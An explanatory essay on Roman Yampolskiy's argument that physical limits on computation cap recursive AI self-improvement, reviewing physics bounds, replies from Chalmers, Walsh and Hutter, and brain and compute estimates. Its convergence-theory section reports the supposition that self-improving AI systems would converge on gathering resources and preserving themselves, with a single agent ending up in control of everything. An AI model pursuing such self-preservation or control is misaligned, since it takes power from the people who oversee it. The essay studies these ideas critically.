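# Yampolskiy's argument that the physical limits of computation bound recursive self-improvement

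## Self-improving software and the physical limits on computing

Recursive self-improvement is a system improving itself, including its ability to make further improvements. It matters in debates about AI because it might take a machine from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued in papers from 2011 to 2015 that physics limits this process because software has to run on hardware. The main reply, which he came to share, is that the limit is so far above the human brain's abilities that it rules out little. The strength of that reply depends on how high the limit is and how firmly physics sets it.

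Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguishes recursive self-improvement from self-modification and self-improvement, two lesser things that programs already do. Self-modification changes how code looks without improving it; virus writers use it to evade detection software. Self-improvement makes a program better at its task, usually by tuning an algorithm that stays basically the same, and the gains soon shrink. In one of his examples, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster might gain 20% the first time it rewrites itself, 3% the second time and nothing after a few more. A recursively self-improving system would repeatedly replace its own algorithm with a different and better one, and each version would be better than the last at designing its successor. Engineering a faster kind of memory counts as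 recursive self-improvement, but buying more memory does not. Yampolskiy calls the process direct when the system makes all the changes itself, and indirect when, for example, people and AI systems design the next system together.

The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every such activity could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

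Four results from physics bear on how far software could improve itself. Landauer's principle restricts how much information a computer can erase with a given amount of energy. Bremermann's limit and the Margolus-Levitin theorem restrict its speed, and the Bekenstein bound restricts its memory. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd used results like these to work out what the best possible one-kilogram computer could do.

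### Erasing information

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing information takes energy. Two different microscopic states of a closed system never evolve into the same state. So if a computer resets a bit to 0 whatever its earlier value, the difference between the two earlier values must be preserved in the random motion of molecules, as heat. Erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026) gives the general form, in which an operation that takes n equally likely states to m equally likely states must release kT ln(n/m) of heat.

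At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. Igor Markov's *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) reports that an experiment confirmed this limit, known as Landauer's principle, in 2012.

*Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) lists several objections to Landauer's limit. Some critics hold that every step of data processing dissipates kT ln 2 of energy, which would make the limit stricter. Others hold that clever engineering could in principle erase a bit with no net energy loss, which would remove the limit. Another objection is that the original argument assumes a computer in thermal equilibrium, which no working computer is. Frank and Shukla (2021), in *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing*, answer that the argument needs only an external heat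 sink at some temperature, regardless of what happens inside the machine.

The larger qualification, which nearly all sides accept, is that the principle applies only to erasing information, which a computer can avoid doing. A NOT gate loses no information, because its input can be worked out from its output. An AND gate does lose information, because an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. The Toffoli gate can compute AND without this loss. It has three inputs, passes the first two through unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. With the third input set to 0, the third output is the AND of the first two inputs, which are preserved in the other two outputs.

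Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can run using only steps that erase no information. The machine records what it does, copies out the answer, then runs backwards to clear the record without erasing information. Because of this method, called reversible computing, Landauer's principle sets no maximum number of logical operations per joule. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) describes reversible computing as the only way around Landauer's limit.

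Reversible computing still uses energy in practice. Lloyd points out that a computer that makes ε errors per second has to expel them, which takes at least εkT ln 2 joules per second. Markov adds that conventional chips lose 30 to 60% of their energy in wires and signal repeaters, where reversible logic saves no energy.

### Speed

Bremermann (1962), in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*, proposed a maximum rate at which any system, living or artificial, can process information. A computer of mass m can use at most mc² of energy to represent information. Bremermann took the uncertainty principle to mean that a measurement lasting a time Δt cannot resolve energy differences smaller than h/Δt, where h is Planck's constant. The computer can represent the most information by dividing its energy into packets of that size and using the presence or absence of each packet as one bit.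 It can then process at most mc²Δt/h bits in the time Δt, which is c²/h, or 1.36 × 10⁵⁰, bits per second per kilogram.

He rounded this up to 2 × 10⁴⁷ per gram and concluded that speed alone would never make exhaustive search work on problems like chess. A computer as massive as the Earth, running for the age of the Earth, could process no more than about 10⁹³ bits, while chess has about 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of moves.

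Bremermann called his limit a conjecture, and Lloyd reports three criticisms of its derivation: that it misreads the uncertainty relation, overlooks the case of several states with the same energy, and ignores nonlinear effects in communication. The misreading is the basic fault, because a short measurement can determine an energy accurately. The relation instead restricts how fast a state with a given spread of energy can change into one distinguishable from it.

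Bremermann's figure has held up better than his argument for it. In *Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information*, Bekenstein and Schiffer derive the same rate by counting signals. A signal of duration τ has energy levels spaced h/τ apart, and at most 2^(Eτ/h) different signals have energy no greater than E. The signal therefore carries at most Eτ/h bits, or E/h bits per second. This proof covers a single channel, whereas Bremermann claimed the limit for any number of channels at once. For many parallel channels, Bekenstein and Schiffer show that a limit proportional to the energy still holds, provided the channels are arranged in a natural way.

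The Margolus-Levitin theorem is better founded. To compute, a machine has to move between states that a measurement could distinguish with certainty, which physicists call orthogonal states. Margolus and Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* that a system needs at least a time h/4E to move from one orthogonal state to another, where E is its average energy above its lowest available level.

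The proof is short. A quantum state is a superposition of energy levels Eₙ with weights |cₙ|², and its overlap with its own starting point after a time t is

S(t) = Σ |cₙ|² exp(−2πiEₙt/h).

The state has become orthogonal to the starting point when S(t) = 0. For all x ≥ 0, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this to each term of the real part of S gives

Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S.

When S is zero, its real and imaginary parts are both zero, and what remains is t ≥ h/4E.

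A system can therefore change state at most 4E/h times per second. With E = mc², this is four times Bremermann's figure. A system that alternates between two states can reach this rate, but Margolus and Levitin show that one passing through a long sequence of different states is limited to 2E/h, half as fast. Dividing the energy among N parallel gates does not raise the total rate, because each gate runs N times more slowly. Lloyd notes in *Computational capacity of the universe* that flipping a bit requires energy but need not dissipate any.

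### Memory

The number of bits a system can hold is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct states it can be in, and entropy measures the same quantity in different units. In 1981, the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed that the entropy of matter with energy E inside a sphere of radius R cannot exceed 2πkRE/ħc, where k is Boltzmann's constant, ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. He wanted to protect the second law of thermodynamics, because dropping matter with more entropy than this into a black hole could lower the total entropy of the universe. Dividing by k ln 2 and setting E = mc² gives the bound in bits, which is about 2.58 × 10⁴³ times the mass in kilograms times the radius in metres.

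Physicists argued for years over what the terms in the formula meant, until Horacio Casini gave a precise version and proved it. Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, call that version widely accepted, but say the broader reading, as a limit on all information that matter can carry, "remains folklore rather than established fact." They tested it on a model of communication with an accelerating receiver. Ordinary bits and quantum bits obeyed the bound. Zero-bits, a weaker quantum resource, violated it unless they restricted the space and energy of the sender as well as the receiver. A computer that writes and reads its own memory inside a closed box looks more like the restricted case, so the bound is probably safe to use there.

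### The ultimate laptop

Lloyd imagined a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre that runs at the limits set by physics. By the Margolus-Levitin theorem, its speed is 4E/h, where E is its energy and h is Planck's constant. One kilogram is equivalent to 8.99 × 10¹⁶ joules, so the computer performs 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

Lloyd based the memory limit on the maximum entropy of a kilogram's worth of energy in a litre, not on the Bekenstein bound. He estimated that entropy by supposing all the matter was turned into radiation, which would settle at 5.87 × 10⁸ kelvin and hold 2.13 × 10³¹ bits. The estimate hardly depends on particle physics, since ten thousand times as many kinds of particle would raise it only tenfold.

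A one-litre sphere has a radius of 6.2 centimetres, for which the Bekenstein bound is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits, or 75 billion times Lloyd's figure. The gap comes from the energy each bit needs. A computer at the bound would use about 6 × 10⁻²⁶ joules per bit. Only waves at least as long as the container is wide carry so little energy, and very few different waves of that length fit in a litre. Nearly all the energy has to go into much shorter waves, around 10⁻¹¹ metres long, which need about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per bit.

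Compressing matter closes the gap between the memory it can hold and Bekenstein's bound, but does so by lowering the bound. A kilogram of matter becomes a black hole at a radius of 1.485 × 10⁻²⁷ metres. Putting that radius into Bekenstein's formula gives 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, which is exactly the entropy of a one-kilogram black hole. Even the longest wave that fits in so small a space is very energetic, and each bit requires about 2.3 joules, the least that the bound permits at that radius. The black hole could still perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, but it would have less than a hundred-trillionth of the memory the matter had before compression, and it would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. Determining whether a black hole can compute anything at all requires a theory of quantum gravity, which nobody has yet.

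Lloyd acknowledged that the litre-sized machine is unrealistic too. He saw no guarantee that anyone would ever reach these limits. The memory would be a plasma at roughly a billion degrees, and the calculation assumes complete control over it. The machine can expel errors only as fast as its surface radiates, so it would overheat if more than about one operation in 10¹⁰ went wrong. Even below that error rate, it would have to take in some 4 × 10²⁶ watts of usable power, about the output of the Sun, and release it as heat.

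He also considered a less extreme computer. A kilogram of ordinary matter contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit, and the natural electromagnetic forces between nuclei and electrons performed the logic at about 10¹⁵ operations per bit per second, the computer would perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. That is about 50 billion times slower than the ultimate laptop, and reading 10²³ bits one after another, at 10¹² bits per second, would take thousands of years. But this design does not require anyone to program an explosion, and its speed seems more useful for judging what a real machine might do.

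### Jordan's counterexample

Lloyd, like many others, took the minimum time between distinguishable states to be the minimum time for a logical operation. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, showed that the two can come apart. Stephen Jordan, then at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, described a quantum computer with a built-in clock that counts off the G gates of a program. The clock does not start sharply at step zero. It starts smeared out over about G steps, all of them padding that does nothing, and the smear then rolls forward through the program. At each moment the state overlaps heavily with the state just before it. The machine passes through only about three fully distinguishable states, however long the program is. As G grows, the speed falls in proportion to 1/G but the energy falls in proportion to 1/G², so the number of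 operations per second per unit of energy rises without limit. (Jordan writes the Margolus-Levitin time as h/2E, not h/4E, but a factor of two makes no difference to a result like this.)

So energy alone does not cap the speed of computing, but Jordan doubts that the universe allows unlimited speed. In his basic design, the ratio of speed to energy grows, but the speed itself grows only if the forces between the parts also grow. He also leaves open whether such a machine could withstand noise.

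Computing speed is still limited if quantum bits have a maximum density and signals have a maximum speed, because a gate that acts on two neighbouring bits takes at least as long as a signal between them. Lloyd's memory figure of 2.13 × 10³¹ bits in a litre puts neighbours about 3.6 × 10⁻¹² metres apart, a distance light covers in 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰ seconds. If every bit acted that fast, the laptop would perform about 2 × 10⁵¹ operations per second, within a factor of four of Lloyd's result. For a machine of that size and memory, a ceiling near 10⁵¹ still holds despite Jordan's objection, but it now depends on the speed of light and the density of memory as well as on energy.

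## Yampolskiy's argument that physics bounds self-improvement

Yampolskiy's papers contain no figure like 10⁵¹. His argument requires a ceiling to exist, whatever its height, and he arrived at it gradually.

### The papers of 2011 and 2014

In *Efficiency Theory* (2011), Yampolskiy defined intelligence as the ability to design algorithms that do better than trying every possible answer (brute force). Most computer scientists suspect that no efficient algorithm exists for a large family of problems known as NP-complete, though nobody has proved it. Yampolskiy argued that a proof would show that intelligence has an upper limit, since no amount of it could find algorithms that do not exist. His argument rested on mathematics, and he mentioned physics only in passing, writing that it had "only hinted" at such a limit and citing Lloyd.

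Physics matters more in *The Universe of Minds* (2014), where Yampolskiy treats every mind as a program and every program as a number written in binary. The supply of minds is endless, because one can copy a mind whose favourite number is N, change the favourite number to N + 1, and repeat, so no mind is the largest. But a program has to run on something, and Yampolskiy suggests that the largest mind that could run may be one whose design reaches the limits physics sets on computing. He cites Lloyd again.

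"Largest" here refers to the size of the program, not its intelligence. The series of minds with ever bigger favourite numbers ends when the number no longer fits in memory, and the last mind is no more intelligent than the first. Yampolskiy extended the argument from size to intelligence a year later.

### The 2015 argument

Yampolskiy posted the "Seed AI" paper in February 2015 and then published it as two conference papers, as he recounted in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a reply to a critic. One of the two, *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, repeats the argument about hardware almost word for word. It has four steps:

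1. Any software that actually runs needs hardware for memory, communication and processing. This is as true of quantum computers as of ordinary ones.
2. Hardware has ultimate physical limits, which no future kind of hardware will overcome.
3. More complex systems have more components, so they need more matter, however small the components are.
4. Matter is therefore related to intelligence, and the matter available in the universe puts an upper limit on the intelligence that anything can reach.

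For the limits on hardware, Yampolskiy cites Bremermann, Bekenstein and Lloyd. He also cites Anders Sandberg, who wrote about planet-sized computers; Scott Aaronson, who asked whether any physical device could solve NP-complete problems efficiently; Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory; and the physicist Lawrence Krauss. He treats their numbers as outside the scope of his paper and relies only on the existence of limits, which he calls indisputable. He mentions neither Landauer's principle nor the ultimate laptop by name, although Lloyd uses both.

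His book *Artificial Superintelligence* (2016), which actually came out in 2015, probably adds nothing on this point. Its chapter on limits has the same section headings as the "Seed AI" paper, and Yampolskiy notes in the paper's conference version that he excerpted the material from the book. In a 2015 review of the book, the blogger behind Bayesian Investor thought it odd to cite Einstein's 1905 paper in a discussion of the physical limits to intelligence, and the "Seed AI" paper has the same citation.

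The argument is stronger without its third step. A machine with finite energy in a finite space has a finite memory. If it has n bits, it can be in at most 2ⁿ states, so it can hold at most 2ⁿ different programs. If every rewrite improves the system by some fixed measure, the system never returns to an earlier program, and the rewriting has to stop after fewer than 2ⁿ steps. This version does not depend on how intelligence relates to matter or on which measure of intelligence is right, because a finite list of programs has a best member on any measure.

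A system could get round this by adding hardware, which raises n, but the process still ends if the matter the system can ever reach is finite. Krauss and Glenn Starkman argued something similar in the 2004 paper that Yampolskiy cites, namely that the accelerating expansion of the universe limits how much information any civilisation could ever process. In the "Seed AI" paper, Yampolskiy adds that his limit holds even if there are many universes, presumably because a machine could not reach the others. He does not explain the claim, and he dropped it from the conference version.

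For Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, n is 2.13 × 10³¹, so 2ⁿ has about 6 × 10³⁰ digits. The machine would run out of time long before it had tried every program. This bound is too large to restrict self-improvement in practice, but the argument only requires it to be finite.

### What a ceiling rules out

Yampolskiy's physical argument supports only the claim that self-improvement cannot go on forever. It does not support the other things "bounded" might mean, such as that self-improvement is slow or that it stops near the human level.

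Yampolskiy describes true recursive self-improvement as open-ended, with improvements that become more substantial over time, and he leaves open whether a system could make infinitely many of them. A physical ceiling on computation rules that out. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), which Yampolskiy cites, Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, distinguishes an intelligence explosion from an "intelligence singularity", which is infinite intelligence in a finite time. He thought the laws of physics would probably prevent a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. But he also thought computers were so far from the limits that turning the Earth into the best possible computer would still produce a vastly different world. Good's intelligence explosion only requires machines to far surpass people, which they can do without becoming infinitely intelligent.

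Yampolskiy does not estimate how high the physical limit on a system's ability is or how far below it humans are, so his argument does not show that improvement would stop near the human level. The limit also does not determine how fast a system would reach it. A system that could improve a billionfold before reaching its limit would need about 30 doublings, which would take about seven months at one doubling a week or 3,000 years at one a century. Yampolskiy asks whether reaching the physical limits would take seconds or years, but does not answer.

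Yampolskiy writes in his conclusion that we are "probably very far" from the upper bounds and "still have plenty of room for improvement at the top." A system that improved itself that much would still look superintelligent to us, even though its improvement could not continue forever. So the 2015 papers contain both the argument from physical limits and the main reply to it.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, tried to draw a slightly stronger conclusion from physical limits. He expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years and doubted only that their intelligence would then grow exponentially. One of his six arguments is that the universe has fundamental limits, which any thinking machine must obey. For example, nothing can accelerate past the speed of light, and nobody can know both a particle's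 position and its momentum exactly. But Walsh grants, as Yampolskiy had a year earlier, that the limits for an electronic or quantum machine are likely to be much higher than those for a brain.

Walsh also describes limits that emerge from complex systems and that no physicist could derive from basic laws. His example is Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain between 100 and 250 stable relationships. Intelligence might have a similar limit. Walsh sees no reason to think that people are close to it, but he also sees "little reason why any such limits are necessarily far beyond our own intelligence."

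If such a limit existed and were low, self-improvement could stop near the human level. Walsh offers this as a possibility but gives no evidence for it, and his example, Dunbar's number, instead suggests a limit that rises as the hardware grows. The number comes from a correlation across primates, in which species with bigger brains live in bigger social groups.

### From matter to intelligence

Yampolskiy defends the step from matter to intelligence by pointing out that matter is also related to energy and to information. Neither comparison is enough to support the step. Einstein's E = mc² gives an exact rate of exchange between mass and energy. For information, Yampolskiy cites the physicist John Wheeler's slogan "it from bit", the idea that physical things ultimately derive from information. The Bekenstein bound would have served him better, but it gives only the most information that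 some matter could hold, not the amount it does hold. Nobody has a formula like E = mc² or the Bekenstein bound for intelligence.

Even on Yampolskiy's own account, adding parts to a system does not make it more intelligent. He does not count buying more memory as recursive self-improvement, and says that a system needs better algorithms to get better at improving itself. By his 2011 definition, intelligence largely means getting the same answer with less computation. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that better software alone could raise effective compute, which is computation adjusted for the efficiency of the software, by about 13 orders of magnitude. If that is right, two machines with the same hardware could differ ten-trillionfold in effective compute.

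Adding matter also has a drawback, because signals take longer to cross a bigger machine. Yampolskiy speculates that a system spreading through the universe would shorten these delays by compressing all its matter into a super-dense unit. But as with Lloyd's black hole, this would also reduce the maximum memory.

Extra hardware does not help with some tasks. Hutter imagines a world in which the only activity is tic-tac-toe. A program can easily learn the perfect strategy, and no amount of computing power could then make anything in that world more intelligent than that program. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end, but no practical computer could do this. Hutter suspects that the universe might contain enough matter for perfect chess but probably not for perfect Go, in which case the amount of matter, rather than the game itself, would limit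 how well Go can be played.

Hutter also discusses a general measure of intelligence, which scores every agent between 0 and 1 for how well it achieves goals across all computable environments. The top score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that makes the best possible decisions but needs infinite computation. Real machines could approach its score but never reach it. Hutter could not say where people fall on the scale, and he doubted they were already near the top but could not rule it out.

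A weaker version of Yampolskiy's inference holds. The available matter and energy limit how much computation a system can do, which limits what any program can achieve in a given time. This puts a ceiling on intelligence but does not imply that intelligence is proportional to matter, and we can infer very little from it about how intelligent a given machine below the ceiling will be.

### The perpetual motion analogy

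Later in the same papers, Yampolskiy offers another argument from physics. He suggests that intelligence is a computational resource like time and space, so a system cannot produce more of it without violating the conservation of energy, as a perpetual motion machine would. If this argument worked, it would rule out even the first step of self-improvement, from any starting point, rather than just set a ceiling.

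The analogy between self-improvement and perpetual motion is weak because intelligence, as far as anyone knows, is not conserved the way energy is. A perpetual motion machine is impossible because it would have to give out energy without taking any in. A computer that rewrites its own software takes in electricity and gives off heat, and thermodynamics does not prevent the new program from being better. For example, programs have learned perfect tic-tac-toe by playing against themselves. Computing time and memory are also unlike energy, since programmers routinely use more of one to save the other.

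Yampolskiy had given a good counterexample himself. In 2011, he held that information cannot be created or destroyed, but that knowledge, meaning information in an efficiently usable form, can be. He also pointed out that brute force can discover efficient algorithms by trying all possible algorithms up to a certain length until it finds a better one. A program that did this would be simple and hopelessly slow, but it would finish with a better algorithm than it started with. The obstacle is the amount of computation the search needs, whereas a conservation law would rule out the result no matter how much computation was available.

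Two neighbouring arguments in the 2015 papers have a similar weakness. One is that a program cannot output another program of greater algorithmic complexity, which is the length of a program's shortest possible description. This is roughly true, and it is the nearest thing here to a conservation law. But a short description does not imply low intelligence. The brute-force searcher has a very short description, and so do the algorithms it would find first.

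The other is a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem, rewrites itself, and then solves it. The rewriting was part of how it solved the problem, so the original program could solve it all along, which contradicts the assumption. Yampolskiy concludes that no program can rewrite itself into one that solves more problems. The proof works only if what a program "can solve" includes everything its successors will ever solve. People usually want to know what a program can solve in a given time. A program that would need a thousand years to solve a problem might spend one year writing a successor that solves it in a day, which would clearly be an improvement.

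The analogy holds only in that improvement uses energy and time. Both are finite, which again limits self-improvement.

### Convergence theory

Yampolskiy also argues that systems that reached a common ceiling would all end up with the same design, a practical approximation to AIXI, whatever program each started from. He calls this RSI Convergence Theory (RSI is short for recursive self-improvement).

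He imagines several systems improving along different paths until each has the greatest intelligence possible. They can still become faster, so each tries to shrink its source code, and eventually each finds the smallest program with that level of ability. If there is only one such program, they have all become the same program. In the conference version, Yampolskiy adds that their goals would converge too, because nearly any system has reason to gather resources and preserve itself.

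From this he concludes that a single decision-making agent would end up in control of everything, and that converged systems in distant parts of the universe could cooperate without communicating, since each could predict the others by simulating itself. Yampolskiy calls the idea that systems converge a theorem in one section heading, but he calls it an intuition in the text and gives no proof. He says it fails if intelligence has no upper limit, if several equally short programs share the top ability, or if the systems specialise in different environments.

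The step about source code looks wrong. The reviewer at Bayesian Investor thought no experienced programmer would expect a system to get faster by minimising its source code. A short program, such as a brute-force search, can be extremely slow, and a fast one may be long because it stores answers it would otherwise have to recompute. Yampolskiy had described this trade-off between time and memory in 2011.

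Physical limits are also a poor reason to expect self-improving systems to share a single design. Lloyd's laptop has a maximum speed and memory, but those limits give no reason to expect one program rather than another. Two systems with different amounts of matter would not even have the same limits.

Hutter reaches a similar conclusion with an argument that does not depend on short code. He argues that if many agents compete for computing power, the ones that use it best will spread and the others will die out, until the survivors all resemble AIXI as closely as their hardware allows. The survivors would have similar aims, but those with different amounts of hardware could still run quite different programs.

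## The reply that the limits lie far above the human brain

### Chalmers and Yampolskiy

The philosopher David Chalmers made this reply in *The Singularity* (2010), before Yampolskiy's 2015 papers. He begins with an intelligence explosion that has no upper limit. A machine works for two years and produces a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The successor does the same amount of work in one year, the next machine in six months, and so on, so that after four years there have been infinitely many generations. Chalmers accepts that the known laws of physics rule this out. But he thinks the process could still push speed and intelligence to their physical limits, and that human processing is unlikely to be "even close" to those limits.

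He gives no figures for the limits, but his argument needs only a finite number of steps. He counts a machine as superintelligent if it is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. If each machine can build a successor that is better by some fixed ratio, perhaps a hundred steps would be enough, even if no further step were possible.

Chalmers notes two possible objections, that humans might already be as intelligent as anything could be, or that they might be at a local peak, with no easy path to anything better. He finds neither very plausible, though he doesn't try to refute them. A high physical limit counts against only the first, since a local peak can be far below the highest one.

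Yampolskiy gave the same reply in his 2017 response to Walsh. He wrote that limits on intelligence "definitely exist" but may be too far away to reach in practice, in which case machine intelligence would still look to us as if it were exploding.

By 2026 he sounded more certain. In September, Nate Hagens, host of the podcast The Great Simplification, asked him whether shortages of energy, metals and water might hold AI back. Yampolskiy agreed that resources are finite but said AI was already so close to the human level that it would "definitely not hit that limit" before passing that level. He also described superintelligence as "something a million times smarter" than people, without saying what he was measuring. He thought recursive self-improvement could start around 2027 but did not know how long it would take after that. He still uses the comparison with perpetual motion, but now applies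 it to the hope of controlling a superintelligence.

### Changing constants and an expanding universe

Yampolskiy's 2017 paper also suggests two ways a system might never reach a limit. The constants of physics might change faster than the system improves. Or the limit might be like the edge of the universe, which a traveller at the speed of light would never reach because space is expanding.

The first suggestion concedes too much. Yampolskiy says that researchers have demonstrated changes in some constants. But the best-known claim, based on light from distant quasars, is that one constant changed by about one part in 100,000 over billions of years, and physicists still dispute it. A system that improved more slowly than that might never reach its ceiling, but its progress would be too slow to count as an explosion. The constants could also drift the other way and lower the ceiling.

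The expansion of the universe makes the limit tighter. Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, assume that the expansion keeps accelerating, as observations suggest. Galaxies beyond a certain distance, called the horizon, then recede faster than light, and nothing that happens there can ever affect us. They imagine a civilisation that sends out machines at nearly the speed of light to turn matter into radiation and beam it home. The machines can usefully travel only halfway to the horizon, which gives them an eighth of the volume inside it. The expansion also stretches the radiation on its way back, so on average only an eighth of its energy arrives. The civilisation therefore collects a sixty-fourth of the energy inside the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules.

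An accelerating universe also has a minimum temperature, about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, and cooling a computer below it takes a constant supply of energy. Dividing the energy available to the civilisation by kT ln 2 at that temperature gives 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits, the most it could process at home. Computing where the energy is found and sending only the results home would give about a sixth as much, because distant computers lose contact with home. The larger figure is about 2³⁹⁹, so computing power could not double every 18 months for more than about 600 years.

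The division by kT ln 2 applies only to a computer that erases information, which a reversible computer can avoid. Krauss and Starkman had considered this in an earlier paper, *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*. They called computing with almost no dissipation "the only remaining hope" for endless thought, but rejected it because a finite supply of information allows only finitely many different computations, and a mind with a finite memory eventually has to erase something to make room.

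So Yampolskiy's analogy fails, but the total is large enough to support his main reply. At ten erasures per FLOP (one floating-point operation, the usual unit of AI computation), erasing 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits would allow about 10¹¹⁹ FLOP. Forethought estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP, so the total would be enough for about 10⁹⁵ lifetimes.

### How much the brain computes

Comparing the brain with these limits requires an estimate of its computing power, and estimates vary widely. The most thorough survey is a 2020 report by Joseph Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy. He asked how fast a computer would have to be to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software. One of his methods counts signals between brain cells. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections that carry these signals. Each receives between 0.1 and 1 signal per second,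 and a computer might need 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal. Multiplying gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough, and less than 10% likely that more than 10²¹ would be needed.

A later estimate by Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and hardware on the forum LessWrong, falls inside this range. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), he objects that Carlsmith's range is too wide because it gives weight to poorly informed guesses. He starts from about 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses that each act once every two seconds and counts each action as one to ten low-precision operations, which gives between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ operations per second.

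The brain runs on about 20 watts. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it performs 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, about five times the 10¹³ that Forethought gives for the best chips of early 2025.

### From the brain to the limits

The table compares three limits with low, middle and high estimates of the brain's speed. The first two come from Lloyd's one-kilogram computers, the ultimate laptop and the less extreme machine that stores a bit on each atomic nucleus. The third is for a computer that uses no more power than a brain and erases ten bits per FLOP at room temperature, with the least energy per bit that Landauer's principle allows. Forethought's figure for such a machine is 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule.

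| Limit | Operations per second | Times a brain at 10¹³ | Times a brain at 10¹⁵ | Times a brain at 10¹⁷ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ultimate laptop | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 5 × 10³⁷ | 5 × 10³⁵ | 5 × 10³³ |
| Lloyd's ordinary-matter computer | 10⁴⁰ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10²³ |
| Landauer's principle, at 20 watts | 6 × 10²⁰ | 60 million | 600,000 | 6,000 |

Lloyd counts simple logical steps, and one FLOP takes hundreds of them, so the speeds of his two machines are roughly 100 to 1,000 times lower when measured in FLOPS. That hardly matters for numbers so large, but the power the machines need matters much more. If the ordinary-matter computer erased one bit per operation at room temperature, it would give off about 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than a hundred times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. It could run only on almost perfectly reversible logic, which nobody knows how to build at scale.

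The third row is therefore more realistic for conventional computers, though its limit may still be too high. It assumes ten erasures per FLOP, which is Forethought's rough estimate for 8-bit numbers. An operation that turns two such numbers into one loses eight bits, and Forethought adds a little for intermediate steps. But an ordinary circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers has about 300 logic gates, most of which lose information. If each gate erased one bit, the limit would be about 10¹⁸ FLOP per joule, or about 20,000 times the brain's efficiency.

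The choice of limit matters a lot in Chalmers's example, where each doubling of speed comes with 10% more intelligence. The ultimate laptop is almost 120 doublings faster than the brain, which would multiply intelligence by about 80,000. A 20-watt machine limited by Landauer's principle could be only 19 doublings faster, which would multiply intelligence by about six. The 10% is only an illustration, and a real machine could use far more than 20 watts. But the reply is much weaker if self-improvement has to come from making brain-sized hardware more efficient.

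A data centre shows how much the power supply adds. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the largest AI data centre in operation, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of power for its computers. At 10¹³ FLOP per joule, that gives 9.5 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, as much as 9.5 million brains. At Landauer's limit, with ten erasures per FLOP, the same power would give 2.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP per second, or 28 trillion brains, about 3,500 for every person alive. (These are peak rates, and chips in practice run well below them. Carlsmith's range also moves both results a hundredfold in either direction.)

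Yampolskiy clearly meant more by "million times smarter" than a million times the computation of one brain, which the building would already have exceeded. Anything beyond that would have to come from software.

### Forethought's estimates

Forethought's 2025 note is the most explicit attempt to add up the gains from software, chips and energy. It measures all three in effective compute and leaves out human obstacles such as regulation. Forethought describes it as a rough research note.

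The software estimate starts with training. Forethought assumed that GPT-6, then a future OpenAI model, would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train, because it supposed that the jump in training compute from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would match the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. A person learns using about 10²⁴ FLOP. If a FLOP in GPT-6 were as useful as one in a brain, GPT-6 would be five orders of magnitude less efficient at learning than a person. Learning could also be more efficient than it is in people, who spend little of their lives in focused study and take in much poor teaching material, and whose brains evolved through blind search within the constraints of biology. Forethought added 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for such improvements, which gave 9 to 17 in total, and took the midpoint, 13.

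Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that present chip technology could become about 200 times more efficient, or roughly two orders of magnitude. Going from 10¹³ FLOP per joule to Landauer's limit would be a gain of about six orders of magnitude, and reversible computing might allow more.

The third source of gains is making more chips and powering them. AI used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and Forethought supposes this share could grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could raise the total energy supply about 3,000 times. Together these give a factor of 300,000, or about five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the Sun's output from space would add another nine orders of magnitude.

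Software and chips together would therefore raise effective compute by 19 orders of magnitude. All three sources together would raise it by 24 orders of magnitude on Earth, and by 33 with the whole output of the Sun.

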